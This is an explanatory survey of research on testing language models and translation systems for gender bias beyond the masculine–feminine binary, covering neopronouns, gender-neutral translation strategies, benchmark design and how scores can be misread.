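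A model's probabilities and its output can differ for mechanical reasons. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which draft all the words of a passage at once and then fix a few at each step. By default, a diffusion model called LLaDA fixes the words it considers most probable first, so a less probable pronoun is more likely to be replaced before it is fixed. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but the manager was a woman in only 21% of its stories. When LLaDA had to choose the main character's pronoun before writing anything else, its stories followed its own probabilities. Most chatbots are not diffusion models, so this can't explain the disagreement that Subramonian and colleagues found.

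Two of that team also read 2,400 continuations. The automatic score checks only the first pronoun, so it missed wrong pronouns further on and counted some pronouns as errors when they referred to someone else. Other problems involved no pronouns. After "Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his", some models wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". Llama-70B tended to avoid pronouns for people who go by "xe", though it used the other pronouns correctly. The automatic score counts such avoidance as correct, whereas GIFI's pronoun accuracy counts it as a failure. Neither measure shows that the model treats one group differently, which seems to be the problem.

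These findings weaken the other figures to different degrees. GICoref is largely unaffected, because it tests how programs read pronouns rather than which ones they write. The percentages from MISGENDERED and GRUFF describe a model's preferences in artificial sentences, as Mewes and colleagues acknowledge, and do not measure rates of misgendering in conversation. The near-perfect scores in MISGENDERED+ show that the best models of 2025 could use "xe" when a prompt consisted of little else, but not that they would continue to do so over a long exchange. GIFI's accuracies come from free writing but are subject to the problems of counting pronouns. ProText is closest to ordinary use and had human checks, though it covers only two models and two prompts. Several methods independently found that older models did worse with most neopronouns than with "he" and "she", so that result is well supported,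 but the size of the gap is much less certain.

Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing a test that matches how people will use the system, and involving the people most affected by misgendering. Even careful human reviewers can't always tell from the text whether someone has been misgendered. For example, if Elizabeth uses the pronoun "he", the sentence "Elizabeth is a girl" may or may not misgender him, because his pronouns don't show which nouns he accepts.

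## Can translation be tested beyond masculine and feminine?

Translators often can't keep a person's pronoun, because the other language may have no settled equivalent. For *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) asked people to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" into their native language. The German speakers repeated the name (*also war Liam glücklich*), left out the second subject (*und war deshalb froh*), wrote *die Person* ("the person") or used the neopronoun *dey*. All four solutions are reasonable, so a test that accepted only one would count the other three as errors.

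### Three ways to translate one sentence

A translator can reword the sentence to avoid gender, use a new or combined form, or offer the user several versions.

| Approach | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | *Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh* | *Liam a eu une bonne note, d'où sa joie* | *Liam ha preso un bel voto ed era felice* |
| New or combined form | *... deswegen freut dey sich* (or *er\*sie*) | *... alors iel était content.e* | *... quindi era contentə* |
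| Several versions | *er*, *sie* or *dey* | *il ... content*, *elle ... contente* or *iel ... content.e* | *contento*, *contenta* or *contentə* |

Neutral rewording stays within standard grammar. The Italian version works because *felice* ("happy") has one form for everyone and Italian can omit the subject pronoun. *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) collects such techniques from 30 institutional style guides, 15 English and 15 Italian. For example, "your neighbors" can become *il vostro vicinato* ("your neighborhood").

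Rewording is not always easy. Italian has no ordinary neutral word for someone's son or daughter. None of the guides' techniques works for "I have never been there", which normally requires *stato* or *stata*. A translator could instead write *Non ho mai messo piede lì* ("I have never set foot there"). Other attempts are only partly neutral, such as *L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere* ("the teacher must answer"), where the noun is neutral but the participle *tenuto* is masculine.

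New gender-inclusive forms add symbols or words to a language. In German, writers put a star before the feminine ending, as in *Student\*in*, and speakers mark it with a short pause. French *iel* combines *il* and *elle*. The Italian schwa, *ə*, replaces the vowel that marks gender and, unlike an asterisk, can be pronounced. It works for words such as *contento* and *contenta*, which differ only in the last vowel. Lardelli (2026) explains in *From Binary Defaults to Contextual Bias* why other words are harder. *Scrittore* and *scrittrice* ("writer") have different suffixes, so a writer has to choose which one to add the schwa to. Using *lə* for every object pronoun would also remove the distinction between direct objects (*lo* and *la*, "him" and "her") and indirect objects (*gli* and *le*, "to him" and "to her").

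Fairslator takes the third approach. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) describes it as a plug-in for any translation system. It looks for ambiguities in the English, asks the user what they mean and rewrites the translation accordingly. It currently translates from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and also handles formal and informal "you". Měchura calls this version a proof of concept and is planning an open-source replacement at the University of Vienna. Asking is the most direct way to find out which forms a person accepts, but it only works if the user knows the answer, which someone reading a translated news article about Liam probably doesn't.

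The English sentence about Liam is also ambiguous. The writer may not know Liam's gender, or Liam may be a non-binary person who goes by "they". *Felice* suits the first meaning well. It is not wrong for the second, but Italian readers will not learn that Liam is non-binary. In *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, Lardelli and Gromann use Ártemis López's terms for the two options. Indirect non-binary language avoids gender, while direct non-binary language uses new forms to make a non-binary person visible. A system may be good at avoiding gender but unable to produce these new forms, so a test of one ability provides little evidence about the other.

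### Why one reference translation is not enough

Suppose the only reference translation is *Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh*. A translation that adds *er* ("he") before *war* contains all nine words of the reference and one wrong word. The translation *Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, also war Liam glücklich* is gender-neutral, but only half of its ten words match the reference. BLEU and similar measures would give the masculine translation the higher score.

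GeNTE, a benchmark for translation from English into Italian, avoids this problem. Its natural English sentences either state a person's gender or leave it open, and each has both a gendered and a neutral reference translation. Researchers use a trained classifier, and more recently also language models, to judge whether a system's translation is gendered or neutral, whatever its exact wording. mGeNTE, the dataset behind *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extends the benchmark to other languages, including German and Spanish.

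The two kinds of sentence follow from how Piergentili and colleagues define the task. A translation should leave gender unmarked if the source does not establish it. If the English uses "she", the Italian should keep that information, so a system that neutralises everything also fails. The definition covers only standard wording, so GeNTE tests whether a system can leave gender open, but not whether it can use a schwa for someone who wants one.

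To test for new forms, researchers can search the output for words such as *iel*, but they need a list of acceptable variants. *FairTranslate* includes one, so a translation with *ul*, another French neopronoun, also counts as correct. The search can still accept a badly formed word. A tool that offers several versions needs a different test, which checks whether the tool prompts the user only when the source is ambiguous and whether each version changes only what the user's answer requires.

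### An early test with invented endings

In 2020, there was even less agreement about which new forms to use. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) avoided choosing by inventing a placeholder article and noun ending for Spanish and German. They further trained existing systems on a few hundred simple sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral nouns, such as "The trainer finished their work". In four of the five versions of this training data, a tag after the noun showed which gender it should have. They then filled 1,826 WinoMT templates with "they", "them" and "their", and counted how often the right noun received the neutral ending.

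Before this training, the systems got 4.2% right in Spanish and 2.7% in German, because of sentences about "someone". After it, the best systems got 56.5% right in Spanish and 27.3% in German. But the best German system also wrongly made the other person in the sentence neutral 28 percentage points more often than before. The best Spanish system almost never made this mistake.

The test sentences also contained the tag, so the systems did not have to work out from "they" which person was meant. The results show that a small amount of training can teach a system to produce a new ending, but not that the system can identify when to use it. Later tests measure more directly whether a system can recognise when gender should be left unspecified.

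### Do systems leave gender open?

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, examined translations by 21 systems from a 2024 competition. They looked at adjectives in dialogue. In "'You're stubborn,' I said to him", the stubborn person is a man. In "'I'm stubborn,' I said to him", the speaker's gender is open. If *N* is the share of adjectives translated neutrally, the measure is

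Δ*N* = *N*(gender open) − *N*(gender stated).

Dawkins and colleagues counted five translation techniques as gender-neutral. In Spanish, for example, "fit" can become *fuerte*, which has one form for both masculine and feminine, or *en forma*. A system can also leave the English word in place or write a double ending, as in *musculos(o/a)*. Czech and Icelandic also have a neuter, though it doesn't usually apply to people.

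When the gender was open because the speaker said "I" or "you", no system changed its share of neutral translations by more than three percentage points in any of the three languages. The systems therefore do not use neutral wording because gender is open. In Spanish, 39% of adjectives were neutral even when the English stated the gender, because many Spanish adjectives have the same form for masculine and feminine. A system that always wrote *fuerte* would misgender nobody and still have a Δ*N* of zero.

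Singular "they" had more effect, but only on five systems, each in one language. Claude 3.5 went from 22% neutral translations in Icelandic to 40%, mainly by adding an ending in brackets to cover both the masculine and the feminine. This avoids guessing whether someone is a woman or a man, but it doesn't include people who are neither. The other four systems gained seven or eight percentage points, which is 13 or 14 of the 176 sentences containing "they". With so few sentences and so many systems and languages, some of these gains could be due to chance.

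The systems are now about two years old. Dawkins and colleagues also show examples in which ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 used the masculine when simply asked to translate. The models gave masculine and feminine versions when told to consider gender, and neutral ones only when reminded that gender isn't binary.

### Do systems have words for a non-binary person?

Lauscher and colleagues tested Google Translate, DeepL and Bing with 164 short English sentences. The sentences contained eight sets of pronouns, including "he", "they", "xe" and an emoji used as a pronoun. Native speakers judged the translations into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not offer Farsi).

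When the services translated "they" with an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral 65% of the time. When they translated "xe" or "ey", they used a gendered pronoun in 56% of cases. More often they copied these two neopronouns unchanged, which may be what the person wants but can also cause errors. "Olivia found eir ring" became a German sentence about *einen Eir-Ring*, which treats "Eir" as a kind of ring. Even "they" caused basic errors, and only half of the Italian translations of sentences containing it were grammatical. In a smaller test from Danish into English, the services never translated the neutral pronoun *hen* as "they" and used "he" about 72% of the time.

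*FairTranslate* tests French forms in more detail. It has 13 French sentences for each of 62 occupations. This gives 806 sentences, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version with an English translation. Four language models translated the English, first with a plain request and then with added instructions that described the French forms and told the model to be unbiased and LGBTQ-friendly. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences were translated with an inclusive French form.

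| Model | Plain request | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0 | 86 |

These numbers are very low, but they partly reflect the design of the test. In 310 of the 806 items, the English gives no clue to gender. For example, "An engineer works at an industrial site" is paired with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French reference, with no indication of which one will be used for scoring, so even a perfect translator would miss two of the three. Still, even if all 86 of Llama 3.3's inclusive translations were among the other 496 items, it would have used inclusive forms in only 17% of them.

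The researchers also instructed the models to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", and the masculine or feminine otherwise. They added this instruction because the models had made every sentence neutral without it. So at least some of the models could apparently produce inclusive forms, but could not select the sentences that needed them.

A separate count of 246 sentences with singular "they" supports this reading. Gemma 2 mostly translated the pronoun as a plural, and even with instructions it did so in nearly half the sentences. Hartmann's test on Reddit posts showed that the best models of 2026 recognise singular "they" in English far better, so this part of the problem has probably shrunk.

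Lardelli tested translation on whole passages from *Schwindel*, a German novel in which the character Delia uses the pronoun *dey*. Twelve translation students used an ordinary translation system to translate one extract into Italian and a chatbot, usually ChatGPT or Gemini, to translate another. Lardelli then labelled each Italian word or phrase where the German had an inclusive form or the Italian needed one.

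| Result in Italian | Translation systems | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine form | 29.2% | 32.9% |
| Masculine form | 17.7% | 0% |
| Pronoun omitted | 33.9% | 16.0% |
| German word left in place | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Schwa or asterisk | 0% | 13.8% |
| Name repeated or other neutral wording | 0% | 9.3% |
| Other | 10.4% | 8.0% |

Only the chatbots produced new forms, and 11 of the 12 students had asked for inclusive language. Some of the forms were malformed. *Fumator\*a* ("smoker") has both an asterisk and the feminine ending that the asterisk should replace. *Amantə* ("lover") is unnecessary, because *amante* is already the same for everyone. The invented forms *ley* and *lem* look like a mixture of Italian and German pronouns.

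The share of omitted pronouns overstates how well the translation systems did. Almost all of them translated the first sentence as *Delia soffre di vertigini fin da quando era bambina* ("Delia has suffered from vertigo since she was a little girl"). The Italian omits the pronoun, which counts as neutral, but *bambina* still identifies Delia as a girl.

The two columns come from different extracts, so small differences between them mean little. Ten of the 12 students used DeepL, so the first column mostly reflects that system. The difference in new forms is too large to dismiss, but it may be due as much to the students' instructions as to the technology.

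In the same workshop proceedings, Di Natale, Schlutter, Chiocchetti and Alber (2026) examine the opposite direction, namely how the strategies used in an Italian source text affect its German translation. The source text matters because a system must recognise a form such as *contentə* before it can find a German equivalent.

### Quality scores that favour gendered translations

Developers often use quality estimation programs, which score a translation without a reference translation. *FairQE* reports how five of them scored neutral and gendered translations from mGeNTE when the English did not specify gender. Each figure is the neutral score divided by the gendered score, so a value below 1 means the program scored the gendered version higher.

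| Program | German | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.964 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

All 15 values are below 1. Some neutral translations may be clumsier, which would justify a slightly lower score. But the same programs also score feminine translations below masculine ones when the English doesn't specify gender, and clumsiness is a much less likely explanation there. The largest gap was in French, where COMETKiwi 23 XL gave a ratio of 0.903. If a developer uses such a program to filter training data or choose between translations, it will tend to reject the neutral ones, even if the translation system can produce them.

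The remedy proposed in *FairQE* is to generate masculine, feminine and neutral versions of a translation and see how much their scores differ. It then combines the original score *q* with a score *r* from a language model instructed to judge without gender bias:

final score = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*q*, where *w* = *B* / (1 + *B*)

For sentences that leave gender open, *B* is five times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If that difference is 0.03, *B* is 0.15 and *w* is 0.13, so the language model contributes 13% of the final score. This helps explain why the correction is modest. With MetricX 24 L, the ratios rose to 0.992 in German, 0.995 in Spanish and 0.988 in Italian, all still below 1.

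### What users want and accept

Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed people affected by these translations, reached through LGBTQ groups. They report 44 participants in one part of the paper and 49 in another. Participants could choose one or more ways for a system to treat their own or their friends' pronouns: avoid pronouns, copy the original, use a matching pronoun in the other language, or list several. A matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users decide where possible, and otherwise choosing options less likely to misgender someone, such as neutral wording.

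Some participants went by a neutral pronoun in English but gave only a gendered one, such as German *er*, for their native language. A test that infers the correct German form from English "they" may therefore expect the neutral *dey* for someone who uses *er*. A benchmark with invented people can avoid this problem by specifying each person's form in advance.

Professional writers don't agree on a solution either. Lardelli and Gromann collected 41 German and 48 Italian news articles about the singer Demi Lovato coming out as non-binary. About 49% of the German articles and 71% of the Italian ones misgendered Lovato at least once. The other articles used a mixture of repeated names, untranslated "they", neutral nouns and, occasionally, new forms. A benchmark that took its references from such articles would contain the same errors.

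Audiences can have clear preferences even without a standard. Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026) studied how Dutch speakers respond to different pronouns in subtitles for the Netflix series *Sex Education*, in which the character Cal goes by "they". The official Dutch subtitles translated the subject pronoun "they" as *die* or *hen*. The translation system ModernMT used the plural *ze* in all 19 of these cases.

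Daems and colleagues asked 77 people how acceptable each pronoun was for a non-binary person. *Die* and *hen* both scored significantly higher than the plural but did not differ significantly from each other. People with a more positive attitude to gender-fair language rejected the plural more strongly. Most participants were under 36 and came from the researchers' own networks, so their preferences may not be typical of Dutch speakers.

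The participants also watched a 90-second scene with one of the three pronouns in the subtitles. The differences between the pronouns' scores were not significant, though *die* again had the highest average. The analysis included only the 46 people who correctly remembered which Dutch pronoun they had seen. Almost everyone who saw *hen* remembered it (23 of 24), compared with 13 of 19 for *die*. This suggests that *die* is less conspicuous, but the analysis left out people who didn't notice the pronoun, and it probably didn't bother them.

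### Language authorities and laws

Schools or ministries may forbid the form that a non-binary person wants. In October 2017, the Académie française declared that inclusive writing put French in "mortal peril", arguing that it would make texts confusing and nearly illegible. A month later, the French prime minister told ministries not to use it in official texts, and described the masculine as a neutral form for terms that can apply to both women and men. In 2023, Italy's Accademia della Crusca advised against the asterisk and the schwa in legal language, partly because such written signs have no basis in speech. The same year, the Council for German Orthography decided that signs such as the gender star are not part of the core of German spelling. Bavaria has banned them in official communication, including in schools and universities, since April 2024.

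The objection about grammar has some merit, as the problem with *lə* shows. The evidence on comprehension favours new forms more, at least in Dutch. Daems and colleagues cite an experiment with newspaper articles in which neither *die* nor *hen* made the text harder to understand. Readers did find *hen* awkward as a subject, unless they had been told that the person was non-binary and used such pronouns. This result doesn't establish whether a French text full of dots is easy to read. Experiments by Gygax, Brauer and others show that readers often think of men when they see the masculine, even when it is meant to be neutral.

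Most of these restrictions apply to new signs and spellings, not to neutral rewording. A Bavarian school can't write *Lehrer\*innen* for "teachers", but it can write *Lehrkräfte* ("teaching staff"). Neutral rewording is therefore safer for official texts about people in general, but it is a poorer choice for a novel about Delia, because the author chose *dey* deliberately. A benchmark needs to specify what kind of text it covers, because the same schwa could be an error in an Italian court judgment and the best translation in a novel.

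## Is it enough to say that a benchmark measures only language?

Researchers who build tests with two genders often say that they measure linguistic forms and make no claim about anyone's identity. Critics answer that such tests still leave people out. Both can be right, because a test's scores can mean what the researchers say they mean even if the field's choice of what to measure leaves people out.

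The defence rests on construct validity. A measurement is valid only for a particular claim, so researchers can make it valid by narrowing the claim, without changing the test. WinoMT is a poor measure of fairness to people of all genders, but apart from mistakes made by the benchmark's own software, it is a reasonable measure of how often a system gives an occupation noun the gender of an English pronoun.

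Muller and colleagues reason in this way when they use gendered nouns as a proxy for social gender. They assume that a list of these nouns captures some important aspects of social gender, enough to compare how often texts mention women and men.

The stated scope also has to be accurate. "Linguistic gender" is too broad a term for a test that covers only "he" and "she", because "they" and "xe" are linguistic forms too. Even Gaido and colleagues, who defined gender by accepted forms, left out speakers who go by "they". Saying that a test measures only language explains why it doesn't cover identity, but doesn't justify limiting it to two forms.

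### Does a disclaimer change anything?

Devinney and colleagues criticise papers that acknowledge non-binary people but then use a binary method. One of their examples is a paper by Dayanık and Padó, who use two categories "to be compatible with existing datasets" and add that readers should not take this as a rejection of non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that it is clearly a rejection, whatever the reason.

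"Rejection" is probably too strong a word. Researchers who enrol only adults in a drug trial aren't denying that children exist. But doctors can't use the trial to choose a dose for a child, and they never will be able to if every new trial enrols only adults so that its results match the earlier ones. Devinney and colleagues describe the same process in research on gender bias, where papers cite each other for the assumption that gender is binary until new work has to share that assumption to fit into the literature.

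Glaese and colleagues tested a chatbot on Winogender and WinoBias in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) by comparing the probabilities of completions such as "He refers to the doctor" and "She refers to the doctor". They kept this method so that their results would be directly comparable with an evaluation from 2021. Google then followed their set-up in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. Winogender also has sentences with "they", but comparing only "he" and "she" completions leaves them out. Each team had a sensible reason to copy the one before, and none of them had to defend using only two categories.

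Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, quotes a related warning from the linguists Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen. A study that starts from the categories "female" and "male" can't reveal that some people don't fit them, so it becomes "a house of mirrors". Larson's clearest example is a 2010 study of Twitter. The researchers found users through sororities, fraternities, and hygiene products for women and men, and labelled their gender accordingly. They tested whether a program could predict those labels from what the users wrote. The program's accuracy, however high, could not show whether the labels were right.

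A limitations section is more useful when it identifies specific problems for later researchers to solve. Devinney and colleagues dislike vague references to "technical limitations", which leave readers wondering whether the researchers tried anything else. They prefer a paper to explain that its method relied on "she" and "he" and could not easily handle singular "they", and that the data contained too few examples of "ze".

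They also describe a case from their own research. They wanted to study how news articles write about women, men and people who are neither, but found that their third category consisted mainly of mixed-gender groups. Because they had defined their categories at the start and checked the data against them early, they had time to collect other texts in which non-binary people appear. If they had only added a disclaimer, it would have been accurate, but they would have learned nothing about non-binary people.

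### Scores that treat two genders as opposites

Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than the number of categories. Calado draws on queer studies, which examines how pairs such as "heterosexual" and "homosexual" get their meaning and what they exclude. In this view, a binary presents two things as symmetrical opposites and so hides the difference in power between them. Calado finds this binary thinking in the methods themselves, mainly those that use word vectors, and describes two "myths".

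The first is that bias is "categorical", something that is either present or absent, and harmful when present. Calado's example is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether the vectors for one group's names are closer to pleasant words than those for another group's. The test gives a single score for several problems. In one study that Calado cites, names that appeared rarely in the training text had more negative associations than common ones. A low score for a minority's names might therefore come from hostile texts or from a lack of texts, and these need different remedies. The objection to combining different harms in one score is sound, although "categorical" is an odd name for this fault, since WEAT's scores are continuous.

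The second myth is that bias is "zero-sum", so that a system is fair once it treats both genders symmetrically. A well-known method from 2016 adjusts word vectors until words such as "babysit" are equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". Gonen and Goldberg later found that this adjustment nearly eliminated the measured bias but left the association with women's jobs. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A report that gave the new score and stated its scope precisely would have been correct, but it would still have misled readers who took it to mean that the stereotype was gone.

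Calado doesn't discuss translation, but the objection applies to WinoMT's ΔG, which is zero when a system does equally well on masculine and feminine nouns. Readers may see a masculine noun used for a woman as an old-fashioned convention, but a feminine noun used for a man as a blunder. The two errors can therefore have different effects even if they are equally common.

Calado's proposed remedy is less convincing. Calado points to work that puts mixed stereotypes such as "the pretty doctor" into the data, and doesn't recommend abandoning the binary. But in the WinoMT experiment with "pretty", accuracy rose because the system relied on a stereotype about women. Calado also leaves non-binary identities to future work, so the paper supports the case against two-category tests only indirectly. If its argument is right, adding a third category would not by itself solve either problem.

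### A test based on Butler's theory of gender

The philosopher Judith Butler argued in *Gender Trouble* (1990) that people create and maintain gender through repeated acts, such as how they dress, speak and introduce themselves, and that these acts do not express an inner fact about them. Butler calls this performativity. In this view, people still can't perform any gender they like, because existing norms determine which acts others will understand, and most repetitions strengthen those norms. Calling a newborn "a girl" or saying that "boys will be boys" is also such an act, and it helps to maintain the categories that the words seem only to describe.

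If Butler is right, researchers can't separate language from people as neatly as the defence assumes. A system that writes only "he" and "she" for millions of users reflects existing usage but also helps to keep other forms unusual. This is a reason to care about what a benchmark omits, though it doesn't make the benchmark's score inaccurate. People who reject the theory can still object to the omission. Devinney and colleagues use Butler's theory but say it is not the only possible one, and Larson argues that no single view of gender suits every study.

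In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher turn the theory into three requirements. A language model should not equate gender with biological sex, should have learned meaningful representations of all terms for gender identities, and should not associate any of them with harmful stereotypes. They tested 16 openly available models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, with 60 million to 71 billion parameters.

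Each sentence in the first set begins with a person who has one of ten sex characteristics, as in "The person who has testosterone is". The researchers measured the probability each model gave to seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term used by some Indigenous North Americans). For comparison, they measured the probabilities of 47 random nouns for things, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse".

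The second set begins with a gender, as in "The person who is nonbinary has", and ends with one of 40 mental or 70 physical illnesses. Here the researchers compared each probability with that for a man:

LPR = log P(illness | nonbinary) − log P(illness | a man)

A positive value means that the model finds the illness more probable for the non-binary person.

In every model and for every sex characteristic, the most probable of the seven endings was "a man" or "a woman". In the largest Llama and Mistral models, it was the conventional one of the two all ten times. The largest T5 model consistently assigned the five other terms a lower probability than a typical random noun, so "courthouse" was a more probable description of a person than "nonbinary". The link between gender and sex was also stronger in larger models (rank correlation 0.89).

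This correlation needs some caution. The measure behind it compares conventional pairs, such as testosterone and "a man", with all other pairs, such as testosterone and "genderfluid". "Genderfluid" is a rare word, so a model may assign it a low probability after any beginning. Two of the ten characteristics are simply "male" and "female", which are connected to "man" and "woman" by definition. The formula as printed also adds 10 log-probabilities and subtracts 60, which would give a large positive score even to a model that assigned all the endings equal probability. The published scores, from 0.42 to 3.22, are too small for that, so the researchers presumably averaged the probabilities in some way. A better comparison, which keeps the ending the same and changes only the characteristic, confirms that "a man" goes with male characteristics more consistently in larger models.

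The results for illness matter more to the dispute over two categories. Compared with "a man", transgender and non-binary terms consistently led the models to favour mental illnesses over physical ones. "A woman" had the same effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral (the larger Mistral model). Someone who compared only women and men would therefore have missed this pattern in those three models.

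Hafner and colleagues did not compare the associations with medical statistics, so some may reflect what people write about real diagnoses. These associations could still do harm if they led a medical program to attribute a transgender patient's physical symptoms to mental illness. The study covers only English, and current systems may differ from its models, which are several generations old.

Researchers can't observe gender identity in text, which is a good reason not to claim to measure it. But this doesn't justify testing only two categories, because the test uses only words and probabilities, and nobody had to determine anyone's identity to run it.

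### Can a broader test be valid?

A more serious difficulty is that non-binary people share no single linguistic form, as Flesch and Burnett's study of French posts showed. Dev and colleagues, who also criticize binary tests, warn that adding non-binary examples to a binary dataset can misrepresent all non-binary genders as a single gender. A category for "they" would show how a system handles "they", but researchers who labelled it "non-binary" would repeat the mistake of equating "she" with women.

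Broader tests can also fail in ways that narrow ones don't. The pronoun measure in GIFI can give a good score to a model that does equally badly on all pronouns. Scoring software can cause problems too. Subramonian and colleagues avoided ready-made coreference programs when checking whom a pronoun referred to, because such programs may not recognise neopronouns and would have added their own bias to the results. A sound test of masculine and feminine agreement is more useful than an index that nobody can interpret, but researchers can keep the narrow test and add a separate one for other forms.

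A middle course is to state in each test item which forms the speaker accepts, and to score the system on whether it uses them. For "I was born in Mumbai", one speaker might accept *nata*, another *nato* and a third *natə*. A fourth might want a wording that doesn't mark gender, such as *La mia città natale è Mumbai* ("My native city is Mumbai"). A non-binary speaker who accepts the masculine would be in the same group as a man who does, and nobody would have to ask about either one's identity.

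Gautam tests something similar in English, called "pronoun fidelity". The text gives a person's pronoun, and the model has to keep using it. Gautam found that large models could often do this in simple passages, even when the pronoun went against stereotypes. In passages that mentioned several people, the models did not reliably match pronouns to people, and often seemed just to repeat a pronoun that had already appeared.

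Such a test would need reference translations for every form it includes, and would have to specify the accepted forms separately for each language, since someone who goes by "they" in English may use *er* in German. It could replace a two-category test of agreement but not a test of stereotypes, because a model can use someone's pronouns correctly and still stereotype them. For example, it would not detect the associations with mental illness that Hafner and colleagues found.

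### What can a high score hide?

Suppose that a system refers to many people, and that a share *p* of these references are to people called neither "he" nor "she". If its accuracy is *a* for people called "he" or "she" and *b* for everyone else, its overall accuracy is

*A* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

A test with only "he" and "she" estimates *a* but gives no information about *b*. The table shows some invented cases in which *p* is 1%.

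| Case | *a* | *b* | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other forms mostly wrong | 99% | 20% | 98.2% |
| Other forms always wrong | 99% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Other forms always right | 99% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Better with "he" and "she", other forms always wrong | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% |

With *a* at 99%, overall accuracy must be between 98% and 99%, so the binary test is a good guide to it. But a system with that result could misgender people who go by "they" every time or never. A developer who went from the first case to the last would see overall accuracy rise, even though the system had stopped getting any of the other forms right. In the first case, 1% of the references account for about 45% of all errors.

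Testing on a random sample of ordinary text wouldn't help much. A sample of 1,000 references would include about ten to people called neither "he" nor "she". If the system got two of the ten right, the 95% confidence interval for *b* would run from about 3% to 56%. Estimating *b* to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 such references, and therefore about 25,000 in all. Writing 250 test items would be much easier. Researchers should also report each form separately, because *b* is itself an average, and good results for "they" can hide bad ones for "xe".

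The MiTTenS results of Robinson and colleagues already showed that an average can hide weak spots within two categories. But a small version of NLLB-200 scored 28.6%, or about two sevenths, in its weakest group, so that group may contain as few as seven passages. When there are many small groups, the worst one will look bad partly by chance. A breakdown is therefore much more informative if it also gives the size of each group.

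### Keeping a score from being misread

The *Gemini* report draws a broad claim from a narrow result. Google's researchers tested for stereotypes with Winogender, WinoBias and BBQ, and noticed that accuracy on most such datasets quickly approached 99%. This suggests, they wrote, that "increased language model capabilities may also reduce these representational harms". The claim is cautious, and "these" limits it to the harms that the datasets cover. In the same passage, the researchers call for new measures that go beyond binary gender. But they still infer a reduction in harm from accuracy on test sentences, and a reader could easily cite the claim as evidence that more capable models are fairer to everyone. Hafner and colleagues found the opposite trend for another problem, with larger models linking gender more closely to sex.

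Good documentation makes such misreadings less likely. Larson proposed four guidelines in 2017 for studies that use gender as a variable:

1. Make the theory of gender explicit.
2. Avoid using gender unless the research question requires it.
3. Explain how people or texts were assigned to categories.
4. Respect the difficulties people may have when asked to state their gender.

For the first guideline, Larson asks researchers to quote a definition or at least answer "What does 'gender' measure?" A reviewer worried that the second might discourage people from checking their systems for bias, and Larson agreed that such checks are a legitimate reason to use gender. For the third, Larson treats people's own statements about their gender as the "gold standard" and asks researchers who assign categories themselves to publish their instructions and report how often annotators agree. The fourth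 concerns details such as an "other" option on a form, which some people find insulting.

Larson applied these ideas in an earlier study, in which participants described their gender in an open text box. They gave eight labels, which Larson grouped as "Gender F" and "Gender M" to remind readers that the categories were the researcher's own. The grouping was still binary, as Larson admits, but readers could see how it was made and criticise it. The guidelines are mainly about real authors and participants. For a benchmark with invented people, the equivalent is to state which cue, such as a pronoun, a name or a voice, determines each label.

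The Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing went further in 2020 and required a "bias statement" in every paper. Reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed the statements. In *How to Write a Bias Statement*, Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2021) say authors should state which system behaviours are harmful, how and to whom, and what their definition of bias might overlook. Their example of what not to write is a vague remark that biased word vectors can "contribute to social injustice". One of their good examples is a statement that coreference systems with fixed, binary gender labels are harmful because they exclude non-binary and transgender people.

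A bias statement can meet these requirements without making the scope clear. Hardmeier and colleagues reprint a full sample statement from a study of occupations. It explains how stereotypes limit what people expect of men and women, but doesn't mention that the study leaves anyone else out. Devinney and colleagues praise a different workshop paper, in which Falenska and Çetinoğlu explain exactly why they use two genders and return to the question throughout. The requirement doesn't seem to have discouraged broader work. Basta, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2025), who organised a later edition of the workshop, note that its papers covered both binary and non-binary gender.

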